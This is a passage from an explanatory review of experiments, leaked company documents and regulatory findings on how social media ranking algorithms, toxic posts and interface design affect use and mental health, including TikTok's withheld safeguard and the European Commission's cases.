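The chronological feed was not obviously calmer, either. News organisations supplied 27 per cent of its posts, compared with 11 per cent in the algorithmic feed, while entertainment accounts supplied 42 per cent, compared with 52 per cent in the algorithmic feed. People who find the news depressing might therefore prefer the algorithmic feed.

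Switching off an algorithm doesn't undo its past effects. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who moved to X's algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists, and that people who switched the algorithm off kept following such accounts. Similarly, someone who followed thirty fitness influencers because Instagram recommended them would still see their posts in a chronological feed. A trial that switches ranking off could therefore find no effect even if switching it on had done harm.

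### Instagram's change of feed in 2016

A study of people whose feed is about to become algorithmic avoids this problem. *The Dark Side of Social Media* (Mandile, 2025) uses Instagram's introduction of an algorithmic feed in 2016 as a natural experiment. Its data come from the Longitudinal Internet Studies for the Social Sciences (LISS), a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly.

Mandile compared people who had an Instagram account with people who used only other social media, before and after the change. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among Instagram users. Suppose teenagers on Instagram averaged 70 on a 100-point mental health scale before the new feed and 66 afterwards, while teenagers on other platforms went from 72 to 71. In this invented example,

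estimated effect = (66 − 70) − (71 − 72) = −3 points

The method compares changes in mental health, so it does not matter that the comparison group's was slightly better to begin with. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a national rise in anxiety, also cancels out.

Mandile found that the algorithmic feed harmed teenagers' mental health. Mandile also tested whether falling stigma or a greater tendency to report problems could explain the result, and concluded that neither could.

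There was evidence that the algorithm worked by encouraging negative social comparisons. For example, a ranked feed could favour the photos that get the most likes, whereas a chronological feed shows a friend's ordinary photos along with the flattering ones. A teenager could then get a more discouraging picture of other people's lives while following the same accounts.

The method is valid only if, without the new feed, the mental health of Instagram users and other people would have changed by the same amount. If the Instagram teenagers in the example would have lost 3 points anyway, perhaps because more of them were girls and girls were becoming more anxious, the true effect would be −1 point instead of −3.

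Researchers can check whether the two groups followed parallel trends before 2016. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but something else could still have made them diverge that year. In August 2016, for example, Instagram launched Stories, photos and videos that disappear after a day. If Stories also encouraged social comparison, the estimated effect of the ranking would include some of the effect of Stories.

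The comparison group, teenagers who used social media but had no Instagram account, may also have seen ranked feeds. Facebook already ranked its feed, and Gauthier and colleagues note that Twitter introduced a feed algorithm in the same year as Instagram. If Twitter's algorithm also harmed people, the comparison group's mental health would have fallen, and the study would underestimate the harm from Instagram's algorithm. Teenagers without an Instagram account may also have been unusual in ways that changed as they grew older.

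Despite these weaknesses, the study can reflect the effects of a platform-wide change, which the randomised trials miss. Instagram changed everyone's feed, so people could adapt what they posted to the new ranking, and teenagers' friends saw ranked feeds too. In the X trial, only a few thousand people changed feeds while the rest of the platform stayed as it was.

### The results compared

| Study | Size and length | Change of feed | Use | Wellbeing |
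|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* | Four weeks | Personalisation off | Lower after the trial | Higher self-rated efficiency |
| Same trial, no-use group | Four weeks | No Douyin | No significant change after the trial | Worse mental health |
| *For you vs. for everyone* | 88 users, two weeks | Less personalised TikTok feed | Less often and for less time | More self-regulation, less enjoyment |
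| Masciantonio and Gugushvili | 612 users, two weeks | TikTok personalisation off | Less problematic use | No measurable change in mental health |
| Kalra | 8 million users, one month | Random posts | 35% less time, 14% fewer posts | Not among the main results |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users, 2020 | Chronological feed | Lower | Not the subject of the trial |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 users, seven weeks | Algorithmic feed on or off | Higher when switched on, no clear change when switched off | No significant change either way |
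| Mandile | Dutch panel, before and after 2016 | Algorithmic feed introduced on Instagram | – | Worse mental health among teenagers |

The results for platform use are much more consistent than those for wellbeing, partly because use is easier to measure. Platforms can record every minute of use, while survey answers about happiness also depend on sleep, work and the weather. The effect on use also seems to depend on what replaces the personalised feed. Random posts sharply reduced the time people spent on TipTop, but X users who moved to a chronological feed, which still showed posts from accounts they had chosen, did not clearly cut back.

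### What the null results can rule out

The X trial is precise enough to suggest that any benefit from switching off the algorithm is small. For people who moved to the chronological feed, the most favourable end of the interval was an improvement of about 0.03 SD. That is about half the 0.06 SD improvement in emotional state from leaving Facebook for five extra weeks.

Allowing for imperfect compliance changes this only a little. If 85 per cent of each group kept to its assigned feed and everyone else used the other one, the share of people using the chronological feed differed between the groups by 85 − 15 = 70 percentage points. The greatest plausible improvement from actually using it would then be

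0.031 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.04 SD

The trial estimates the effect of switching the algorithm on less precisely than the effect of switching it off, because fewer people had started on the chronological feed. The confidence interval for switching it on includes a fall in wellbeing of 0.10 SD, so the trial cannot rule out a harm larger than the benefit of leaving Facebook. The effect of switching it on is nonetheless more relevant to how algorithms affected people when platforms introduced them.

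The TikTok trial by Masciantonio and Gugushvili was far smaller, with 612 users. If they were split evenly between two groups, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about ±0.16 SD. Adjusting for initial scores would reduce this to about ±0.11 SD if those scores had a correlation of 0.7 with the final ones. The trial could easily miss an effect as large as that of leaving Facebook.

Some people may also benefit even if the average effect is near zero, but Gauthier and colleagues say their sample was too small to test reliably for differences between groups of users.

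The null result on X does not contradict Mandile's finding of harm among teenagers on a photo-sharing app, where they can compare their looks with those of classmates. Participants in the X trial were about 50 years old on average, and X users mostly read about news, politics and entertainment. The trial's seven weeks may also be too short for a change in ranking to affect mental health.

The trials' main results do not include information overload or fatigue. A less personalised feed could change how tiring an evening of scrolling is without changing life satisfaction.

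### Whether a less personalised feed is only duller

People might use an unpersonalised feed less because it no longer keeps them scrolling on impulse, or because it bores them. The Kleinberg model of impulsive scrolling separates these explanations by treating moreishness (p, the chance that a person continues to the next post on impulse) as distinct from the value of the posts.

In the invented example below, a personalised feed has very moreish posts (p = 0.95). Each post is worth 3 points, and the user has a 0.9 chance of staying interested after it. The less moreish feeds have p = 0.8. In the duller feeds, each post is worth 2 points and the chance of staying interested is 0.8. As before, each post takes up time worth 1 point.

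| Feed | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Gain from wanted posts | Loss from unwanted posts | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 10 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Less moreish | 10 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Duller | 5 | 19 | 5 | 19 | −14 |
| Less moreish and duller | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

In the model, all three alternative feeds shorten the session, but the user is better off only with the feed that is less moreish and no duller. The feed that is only duller makes each visit a waste of time, so the user would stop opening the app. The feed that is both less moreish and duller cuts the session from 29 posts to 9 and leaves the user as well off as before.

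The results from TikTok resemble the last row. In the Amsterdam study, people used the app less and controlled their use better but enjoyed it less. In the larger trial, problematic use fell and mental health stayed about the same. Both studies fit the idea that personalisation makes a feed more enjoyable and harder to leave, although neither measured moreishness directly.

The fall in time per post on TipTop is some evidence that the posts interested people less. Kalra concludes that users value personalisation. If the algorithm only exploited their impulses, it would be hard to explain why it was useful to them.

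Douyin use after the trial is harder to interpret. People who had gone without personalisation continued to use the app less even though they could switch personalisation back on, so a dull feed can't be the whole explanation. They might have lost the habit, or the algorithm might have become worse at choosing videos after a month without their data. Gao and colleagues planned to ask participants whether the recommendations had got worse.

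But both explanations should also apply to people who stopped using Douyin for the month, and their use did not fall significantly afterwards. A month of poor recommendations may have lowered people's opinion of the app, while a month away did not change their opinion or made them miss it. The lower opinion of Douyin in the group without personalisation fits this explanation. The two groups might also differ only by chance, since a significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other doesn't show that the effects were different.

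Researchers could test the role of dullness more directly by adding a third group to a trial. One group would switch off personalisation, another would keep the normal feed, and the third would keep the normal feed but be paid to cut their use by as much as the first group did. If the first and third groups felt equally good, the benefit would come from spending less time on the app. If the first group felt better, the posts or the way people scrolled through them would matter too.

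About a quarter of the participants in the X trial had already chosen the chronological feed, although the algorithmic one was the default. They used X slightly more often than the others and were more likely to use it for news, so at least some people who reject the algorithm seem to want a different feed rather than less time on the platform.

Removing personalisation for everyone would also take it away from people who have no trouble stopping. Makarin and Mandile suggest disabling addictive features more widely as one possible remedy, but they urge regulators to be cautious because people get a lot of value from social media, and addictive behaviour explains only part of that value.

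## Experiments that change the posts or the interface

Switching off personalisation changes nearly everything in a feed at once, so it can't show which posts, if any, were making people unhappy. Other researchers have hidden, added or moved particular kinds of posts. In a 2026 trial that removed hostile posts, people became more, not less, anxious, depressed and lonely.

### Hiding toxic posts

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit. They defined a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is somewhat likely to make people leave a discussion. The extension used Perspective, a program from Google's Jigsaw unit that predicts what share of people would call a text toxic. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.33, and posts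 further down the page moved up to fill the space.

The researchers recruited Americans who used social media on desktop computers, telling them only that the study was a paid chance to improve their experience. They ran one wave during the 2024 presidential campaign and another in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned the 1,394 people who enrolled to four groups.

| Group | Planned share of participants | What the extension hid | Toxic share of what people saw |
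|---|---|---|---|
| No hiding | 20% | Nothing | 7.63% |
| Random hiding | 20% | A similar amount of content, chosen at random | 7.86% |
| Toxicity | 30% | Toxic posts and comments | 0.07% |
| Toxicity and alienation | 30% | The same, plus content that treats opponents as inferior or less than human | 0.03% |

The researchers included the random-hiding group to check whether losing posts is upsetting in itself. It seems not to be, since symptoms in this group were 0.08 SD lower than in the group with no hiding, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As planned, they then compared the two groups without toxic posts with the other two.

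After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 SD higher among people who had toxic posts hidden from them (95 per cent interval about 0.05 to 0.25). Anxiety rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale and depression by 1.0 point on a 27-point scale. The increase was 0.20 SD compared with random hiding alone. It was still 0.13 SD at twelve weeks, although fewer people answered that survey.

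The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale started at 31 per cent and rose by 12 percentage points relative to the comparison groups. This is surprisingly large, because if scores followed a bell curve and everyone's rose by 0.15 SD, the share would increase by only 5 or 6 points. The change may have been concentrated among people already close to the cut-off, or chance may have exaggerated it.

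Participants' expectations are less likely to explain this result than the results of experiments where people leave a platform. Participants did not know what the extension did, and those whose feeds had toxic posts hidden were no more likely than the others to say that their social media experience had changed. Jigsaw, which makes software for detecting toxicity, helped to pay for the trial but has no obvious interest in this result.

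### Why people might miss hostile posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that hostile posts also provide company. An angry post from a friend shows what the friend cares about, and an argument in the comments shows that other people are around. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD when the toxic posts were removed, the largest change among the possible explanations the researchers measured. Anger and fear of missing out hardly changed.

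The loneliness result comes from only 171 people because the researchers added the loneliness questions too late for the first wave's six-week survey. Including the first wave's twelve-week answers reduces the estimate to 0.21 SD, which is still statistically significant.

People may also feel better about themselves when others behave badly. Participants who no longer saw toxic posts rated themselves 0.19 SD less favourably relative to other people, but this result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

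The increase in symptoms was larger among people whose feeds contained more posts from personal accounts, as opposed to pages and public figures. It was 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 SD for Reddit users, who mostly read about topics rather than people they know. It was also much larger among Democrats and Republicans than among independents. Democrats and Republicans would have lost many toxic posts from their own side. On Facebook, 48 per cent of the toxic political posts favoured the user's party and 11 per cent favoured the other party, while the rest were unclear.

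These patterns fit the explanation but don't prove it, since the researchers could not randomly decide who had friends in their feed. The result for the random-hiding group is also harder to explain this way. Its members lost a similar amount of content, presumably including some of their friends' posts, but felt no worse. If people were missing company, they must have been missing something specific to heated posts.

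### What the toxicity trial leaves out

The extension worked only on desktop computers, and participants estimated that they did about a third to two-fifths of their browsing on other devices. Only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled are in the main analysis, although people from whom the extension hid toxic posts were no more likely to drop out than the others. The trial measured the effect on readers, but not on the people whom toxic posts attack. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues do not think platforms should stop moderating, and suggest putting a warning on toxic posts and letting users decide whether to look.

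The trial also relied on one program's text-based definition of toxicity. A polite video about extreme dieting would not count as toxic, nor would footage of a road accident. The result therefore provides little evidence about the posts that worry parents most.

Even for toxic posts, the effect of a ranking would probably be smaller than the effect of removing them all. Suppose a different ranking reduced the toxic share of a feed by 2 percentage points. If the effect is proportional, symptoms would rise by

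0.15 × 2 ÷ 7.8 ≈ 0.04 SD

This is small, and it is in the opposite direction from what critics of engagement-based ranking would expect.

### Five rankings designed to do good

Several of the same researchers took part in a larger experiment that mostly rearranged or replaced posts. For about six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Three of the alternatives came from a competition among researchers, and the organisers chose the other two.

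| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on political polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No significant change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | No significant change |
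| Diverse Approval | Replaces posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expects supporters of both parties to value | No significant change |
| Add News | Inserts news on the user's interests from 95 credible outlets | −0.044 SD |

Polarisation here means the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one. It fell by 0.027 SD across all five rankings. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap narrowed by about 1.5 points, equivalent to two and a half years of its long-term increase in the United States.

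Wellbeing did not change significantly. The researchers measured it with five statements about, for example, whether people had felt cheerful, calm or rested. The experiment was precise enough to detect a change of 0.038 SD in another survey measure, so it could probably have detected a similar change in wellbeing, which would be smaller than the benefit of leaving Facebook in the 2020 trial. But averaging five different rankings could hide a benefit from one and a harm from another.

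People's experience of the platforms did get slightly worse. This measure covered whether they had recently felt a meaningful connection with someone, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly or seen content they considered bad for the world. The decline was largest with Add News (−0.068 SD) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064 SD). The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that extra news about political opponents may simply be "a downer", and notes that the team had not tested the rankings on users first. The researchers also asked people in their feeds whether reading the platform that day had made them angry, sad or disgusted. They found no significant effect, but relatively few people answered.

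This result is compatible with the harm found in the toxicity trial. Only one of the five rankings was designed to move toxic posts down, and users who scrolled far enough could still see them. Asking people how cheerful they feel may also miss changes that an anxiety questionnaire would detect.

The new rankings had little effect on how long people used the platforms. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The increase on X shows that the company's own ranking did not even maximize the time people spent there.

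### Whether users want what the ranking selects

The Twitter experiment by Milli and colleagues also compared anger and hostility in the ranked and chronological feeds. Among political tweets, 62 per cent of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed, so most of the anger would have been there without the algorithm. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46 per cent and 38 per cent respectively.

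The ranked feed raised readers' happiness by 0.12 SD, as much as it raised their anxiety, although it raised their anger more. Tweets from the other political side made up 16 per cent of political tweets in the ranked feed, compared with 11 per cent in the chronological one.

The researchers also asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets selected by Twitter's algorithm to those in the chronological feed (0.06 SD), but they liked its political tweets less (−0.18 SD). This suggests that Twitter was using people's reactions to select political tweets they would rather not have seen.

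Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets by these answers and kept the top ten. The resulting feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-based one, and made readers happier. Some improvement was to be expected, because people presumably dislike tweets that make them feel bad, and because the researchers used answers that people had already given, which a real platform would have to predict.

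The new feed also had a political drawback. It showed fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the reader's opponents. People evidently mind hostility less when they agree with it. This fits the toxicity trial, in which many of the posts removed from people's feeds had supported their own party.

### A quieter feed on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build feeds for its users. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) tested three such feeds around the 2024 American election. One ranked posts by engagement, one showed them in chronological order, and the third reduced the influence of the politically extreme accounts that engagement-based ranking tends to promote. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take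 the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), about 2,000 people each used one of the feeds for eight weeks.

People with the engagement-based feed saw 57 per cent more political posts than those with the chronological feed, and overestimated how much the two parties' supporters disliked each other. The third feed did not select posts by topic or tone, but it contained fewer toxic and political posts than the engagement-based one, and people said they enjoyed Bluesky more with it.

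The third feed may not be the only reason for this. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that people also had a positive experience with the chronological feed. The engagement-based feed may have been the least pleasant of the three.

The researchers treated enjoyment as an exploratory outcome. In surveys, they asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "I look forward to engaging with content on BlueSky", but did not ask about anxiety, depression or satisfaction with life. Kellogg Insight quotes William Brady, who led the study, as saying that people did not leave the new feed out of boredom. However, participants had to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so even bored participants had a good reason to keep logging in.

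### A bedtime reminder that kept people awake

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to persuade people to go to bed by having 28 celebrities record short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the results in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

For about a week, the platform raised these clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 per cent of its users. The increase stopped once a user had received one clip. The average user received about 400 videos a day, so this directly changed at most one recommendation in 400. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. About 18 per cent of the first group received a clip, compared with 2 per cent of the second.

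The campaign backfired. In the group with the higher scores, total time on the app rose by 2.2 per cent and time between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by nearly 15 per cent. These averages include people who never received a clip. Total use remained about 1 per cent higher for six weeks after the campaign, and night use was still 3.6 per cent higher after eight weeks.

The researchers treated each user's eight days of data as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are. But even if eight days from one person were no more informative than one, the margins of error would be less than three times as wide, and both increases would still be statistically significant. Users who never opened the app at night showed no effect, as one would expect.

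Luo and colleagues think the recommender system had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos, and couldn't correct the error because it seldom showed those people any. In their account, people's reactions to the clips provided the missing data, and the system adjusted. Afterwards, it recommended more celebrity videos, games, anime and sport, and fewer videos about books, cars and farming.

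The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. The shifts between topics were small, with games rising from 3.9 per cent of recommendations to about 4.1 per cent. Users also watched a larger share of what the app recommended in almost every category. Better recommendations or a new habit of watching late at night could explain that increase.

A friendly message from a film star may also be too appealing to work like the dull breaks in the Kleinberg model. The experiment did not measure sleep or mood, so it can't show whether the extra viewing hurt anyone, but it shows that a small change to a ranking can have large and lasting effects on use.

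### Changing autoplay and infinite scroll

A reminder to sleep is still a post in the feed, so the campaign did not test the interface on its own.

Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, compared the normal TikTok app with three altered versions in a laboratory study of 20 people in Turin. The participants were 21 to 28 years old, and five had given up TikTok within the previous six months. They logged in to their own accounts on a tablet and used the four versions in different orders. In one altered version, the feed stopped after a fixed number of videos until they chose to load more. In another, each video stayed paused until they tapped it. The third had both changes.

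A researcher interrupted each session after 4 to 12 minutes. Participants then guessed how long they had been scrolling and answered 11 questions about their sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences.

| Version of TikTok | Sense of agency (average score) | Average overestimate of time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.56 | 4.5 minutes |
| Load more | 4.75 | 4.6 minutes |
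| Tap to play | 5.25 | 3.3 minutes |
| Both changes | 5.20 | 3.1 minutes |

Having to tap raised the sense of agency by 0.69 points, or about 0.7 SD. The effect of loading more videos was much smaller and could have been due to chance. In all four versions, people overestimated how long they had been scrolling. Absorbed people usually underestimate time, so this is not what we would expect if TikTok absorbs people so much that they lose track of it. Monge Roffarello and De Luca suggest that a rapid series of unrelated videos may keep the mind busy rather than absorb it. That would fit the idea that short videos can overload people, but the experiment did not measure overload.

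Participants preferred the version that gave them less sense of control. They didn't mind pausing to load more videos, but many found it annoying to tap each one. One said they opened TikTok "to let myself be carried along", and people who use it for that reason may not want more control.

The large effect of tapping on people's sense of control is unsurprising, because a person who has to start every video is doing more. They would not necessarily find it easier to stop. The researchers ended every session themselves, so the experiment could not test whether either change would make people stop sooner or feel better afterwards.

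A trial in daily life could add a stopping point to some people's apps for a month, leave other people's unchanged, and record when both groups stop scrolling and how they feel the next morning. Outside researchers would find this difficult, because most people use TikTok on their phones and phone apps are much harder to modify than websites. Monge Roffarello and De Luca used the web version for that reason. Such a trial would probably need the company's help, and it would have to last long enough for people to get used to the interruption.

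### Why ranking and posts can't be fully separated

A ranking affects people mainly through the posts it chooses, so the harm from ranking is hard to measure separately from the harm from posts. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that Twitter's users write about 400 million posts a day and that each user reads only a few hundred. A user therefore sees roughly one post in a million, and two rankings could give the same person almost entirely different feeds.

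The effect of a post also depends on who sees it. Suppose an app has 100 users and shows them 1,000 diet videos in total. Ten of them are vulnerable, and each video they see lowers their mood by one point. The other 90 are unaffected. The vulnerable users watch these videos for longer, so a ranking based on watch time sends most of the videos to them.

| How the app distributes the videos | Videos per vulnerable user | Videos per other user | Total loss of mood |
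|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 10 | 100 points |
| By predicted watch time | 60 | About 4 | 600 points |
| It removes them all | 0 | 0 | 0 points |

Removing the videos would prevent all 600 points of harm, and distributing them at random would prevent 500. One researcher could correctly conclude that the videos cause all of the harm, and another that the ranking causes five-sixths of it. A third might show the videos to randomly chosen people, find an average loss of 0.1 points per video, and calculate that 1,000 videos do 100 points of harm. The third researcher would miss most of the harm because the ranking tends to show the videos to the people they hurt, and the experiment would not.

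The same problem could affect benefits. The toxicity trial hid posts that the platforms had selected for each user, many from friends or political allies. People might not have missed equally rude posts from strangers.

The posts people see also change the ranking. In the experiment with the sleep reminders, a single clip seems to have affected recommendations for weeks. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, describe a political feedback loop in which people's feeds become more one-sided as they respond to posts they agree with. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* proposes a different loop, in which Democrats on X reply to posts they object to and the algorithm then shows them more of these posts. Researchers have not yet tested this second loop with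 an experiment.

If either theory is right, an experiment that changes the posts someone sees will eventually change how the platform ranks posts for them too. This doesn't seem to have happened much in the toxicity trial. Toxic posts made up 8.6 per cent of what the platforms supplied to people who had such posts hidden, counting the hidden ones, and 7.8 per cent of what they supplied to the other participants. The difference could be due to chance.

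Finally, rankings influence what people write. If angry posts reach more readers, a politician who wants attention has a reason to sound angry. People who use a chronological feed will then see angrier posts too, even though no algorithm chose them. Small trials miss this effect because they change so few feeds that hardly any writer would notice.

Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them. Journalists and politicians would have an incentive to be more constructive, and users who had become less hostile would share less hostile posts. The effect on wellbeing is harder to predict. People might write friendlier posts that provided as much company as the angry ones, or they might write less and leave their friends lonelier.

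To find out, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities, so that it affected writers and readers together. Mandile's study of Instagram covers a change of this kind, but it can't separate how the new ranking affected what teenagers saw from how it affected what their friends posted.

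## Company documents, court cases and regulators' findings

Platform companies can test changes to how content is ranked on millions of people and track them for a year, but they publish few of the results. Much of what outsiders know about these tests comes from lawsuits, leaks and regulators. In American litigation over social media addiction, Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap handed over more than 6 million internal documents, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *TikTok Withheld a Safety Feature From Millions* (2026). Courts have sealed some of these documents, and the public knows others mainly through extracts that one side's lawyers chose to support their case.

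### TikTok's control group

In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to break up runs of videos on subjects such as extreme dieting and loneliness. By early 2022 it had given the new algorithm to 90 per cent of its American users. The other 10 per cent, about 15 million people, kept the old one as a control group.

Bloomberg Businessweek reported on a sealed 14-page document that TikTok's safety and algorithm teams wrote in March 2023 after examining the account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. Less than a month before his death, TikTok had randomly placed his account in the control group of an experiment. TikTok sent the account 7,563 videos in his last two weeks. About 73 per cent concerned subjects such as mental health struggles, suicide awareness or the end of a relationship but did not break TikTok's rules, and almost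 10 per cent did break them. The teams thought his searches for songs about loneliness and hopelessness had probably prompted the recommendations.

Perfect enforcement of TikTok's rules would therefore have removed only about one in eight of the videos on these themes. Most of the rest might have been harmless to someone who saw one a week. TikTok's ranking system showed him thousands in two weeks, though in response to what he searched for and watched.

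TikTok randomly assigned about 15 million people to one group and 135 million to the other, and changed only how the feed chose videos. This is close to the experiment that outside researchers would like to run. Comparing the two groups could show how the safeguard affected what people saw, which a single account's history can't. With groups this large, TikTok could have detected a difference of less than 0.001 standard deviations in anything it measured for everyone.

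Bloomberg's article gives no results from the comparison. TikTok's teams described withholding the safeguard as a balance between safety and the ability to measure the safeguard's effect on daily active users and other "core metrics". Such figures could show whether a more varied feed made people use TikTok less, but the company would also have had to ask users whether it made them feel better.

TikTok told Bloomberg that the test was a routine way to check whether safety changes were working as intended, and that it had since refined how it runs such tests. A former leader on its safety team agreed that such tests are common, but said this control group was much too large and the test should have excluded minors and dangerous content. The teams who reviewed the account recommended cutting the control group to under 1 per cent of users and shortening the test from as long as a year to seven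 days. According to an update to their document, the smaller group still left at least 1.8 million Americans without the safeguard.

Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*, a blog post critical of TikTok, acknowledges that people with the new algorithm probably still saw some depressing videos. The safeguard's effect could have been large or small.

The document is fairly credible about what TikTok did, because staff wrote it for colleagues and had little reason to make the company look worse. But they wrote it after a journalist asked about one account, so it wasn't meant to estimate the effect on users in general. In *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment*, Carville (2026) reports that Senator Blackburn and another American senator asked TikTok for an unredacted copy and a list of other experiments that had withheld safety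 features. Their letter cites Bloomberg for its account of the test, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Meta's deactivation study

Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes Project Mercury, a 2020 study by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen on the effects of leaving Facebook. The study came to light in a lawsuit by American school districts. According to internal documents in the filings, participants felt less depressed, anxious and lonely after a week without Facebook, and compared themselves with other people less.

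The school districts allege that Meta then stopped the research instead of publishing it. They say Meta decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings, while a staff member insisted that they were valid (also reported in Carrier Management, 2025). Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said the company stopped the research because its method was seriously flawed. Firstpost reports that he also pointed to a journalist's caveat that the published account relied on the plaintiffs for context.

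The concern about media coverage is reasonable, since people's expectations can affect their answers, but it applies equally to the published deactivation trials. Most of those trials found a small benefit, so a positive result from Project Mercury would not be surprising.

The published summary of the results gives the direction of the change, but not its size, the number of participants or how Meta chose who would leave. Without those details, readers can't compare the study with the published trials or judge whether the word "causal" in the filings is justified. Like any deactivation study, it also couldn't isolate the effect of the ranking.

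If the allegation is true, it is also a reason to be careful with the published research, because a company that shelves unwelcome results would make harm look smaller than it is. Publication bias in journals can instead exaggerate harm.

### The European Commission's case against TikTok

Regulators can demand internal data without waiting for a leak. The European Commission opened an investigation of TikTok in February 2024 under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess the risks they pose and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Commission therefore has to decide whether TikTok did enough about the risks, but does not have to estimate how much harm TikTok caused.

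The European Commission has issued two preliminary findings that relate to ranking. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) announced the first in February. The second, in November, was about "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending more of whatever a user has watched.

| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system | The recommender system behind the For You feed |
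| Risk | Compulsive use | Repeated videos about, for example, sadness, isolation or body image |
| Why existing tools fall short | Time limits are easy to dismiss, and parental controls take time and skill | Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and "Not Interested" stops working after a while |
| Changes wanted | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen breaks and adapt the recommender system | Give more weight to stated preferences and stop relying on viewing time |
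| TikTok's response | "Categorically false and entirely meritless" | "Fundamentally inaccurate" |

The Commission drew on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and answers to questions for its February finding, as well as published research and interviews with experts, including some on behavioural addiction. It concluded that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok's existing measures include badges for users who stick to their limits (Euronews, 2026). Computer Weekly reports that TikTok promised to challenge the findings "through every means available".

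The Commission also argued that a constant supply of new videos rewards users and puts their brains into "autopilot mode", which research suggests may lead to compulsive behaviour. Ge and colleagues, however, regard the role of unpredictable rewards in short video as unproven. The February finding covers the interface and the recommender system together as one addictive design, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

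For the November finding, investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). Officials argued that such videos could look harmless individually but do damage through repetition, particularly to young and vulnerable people. If they are right, a platform could remove every video that broke its rules and still cause harm by how it ranks the rest.

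Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. This kind of analysis can measure how repetitive a feed is but not, by itself, how much the repetition changes anyone's mood. Officials are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game the tests, but the secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking the results.

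The audit by Kaplan and colleagues only partly supports the criticism of the "Not Interested" button. In the audit, the button worked while accounts kept using it, but rejected topics sometimes returned later. The audit did not cover videos about sadness, which TikTok's system may handle differently.

Neither finding is final. Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, still describes the February finding as preliminary, and TikTok can respond to the November finding before the Commission decides. Ten days after the November finding came out, Dittmer (2026), an Amnesty International researcher, also called it preliminary in the commentary *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*. A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

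In July 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook. Meta disagreed, saying the Commission had not properly taken account of the company's measures to protect teenagers. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis for that finding "contestable".

### Design or posts in American law

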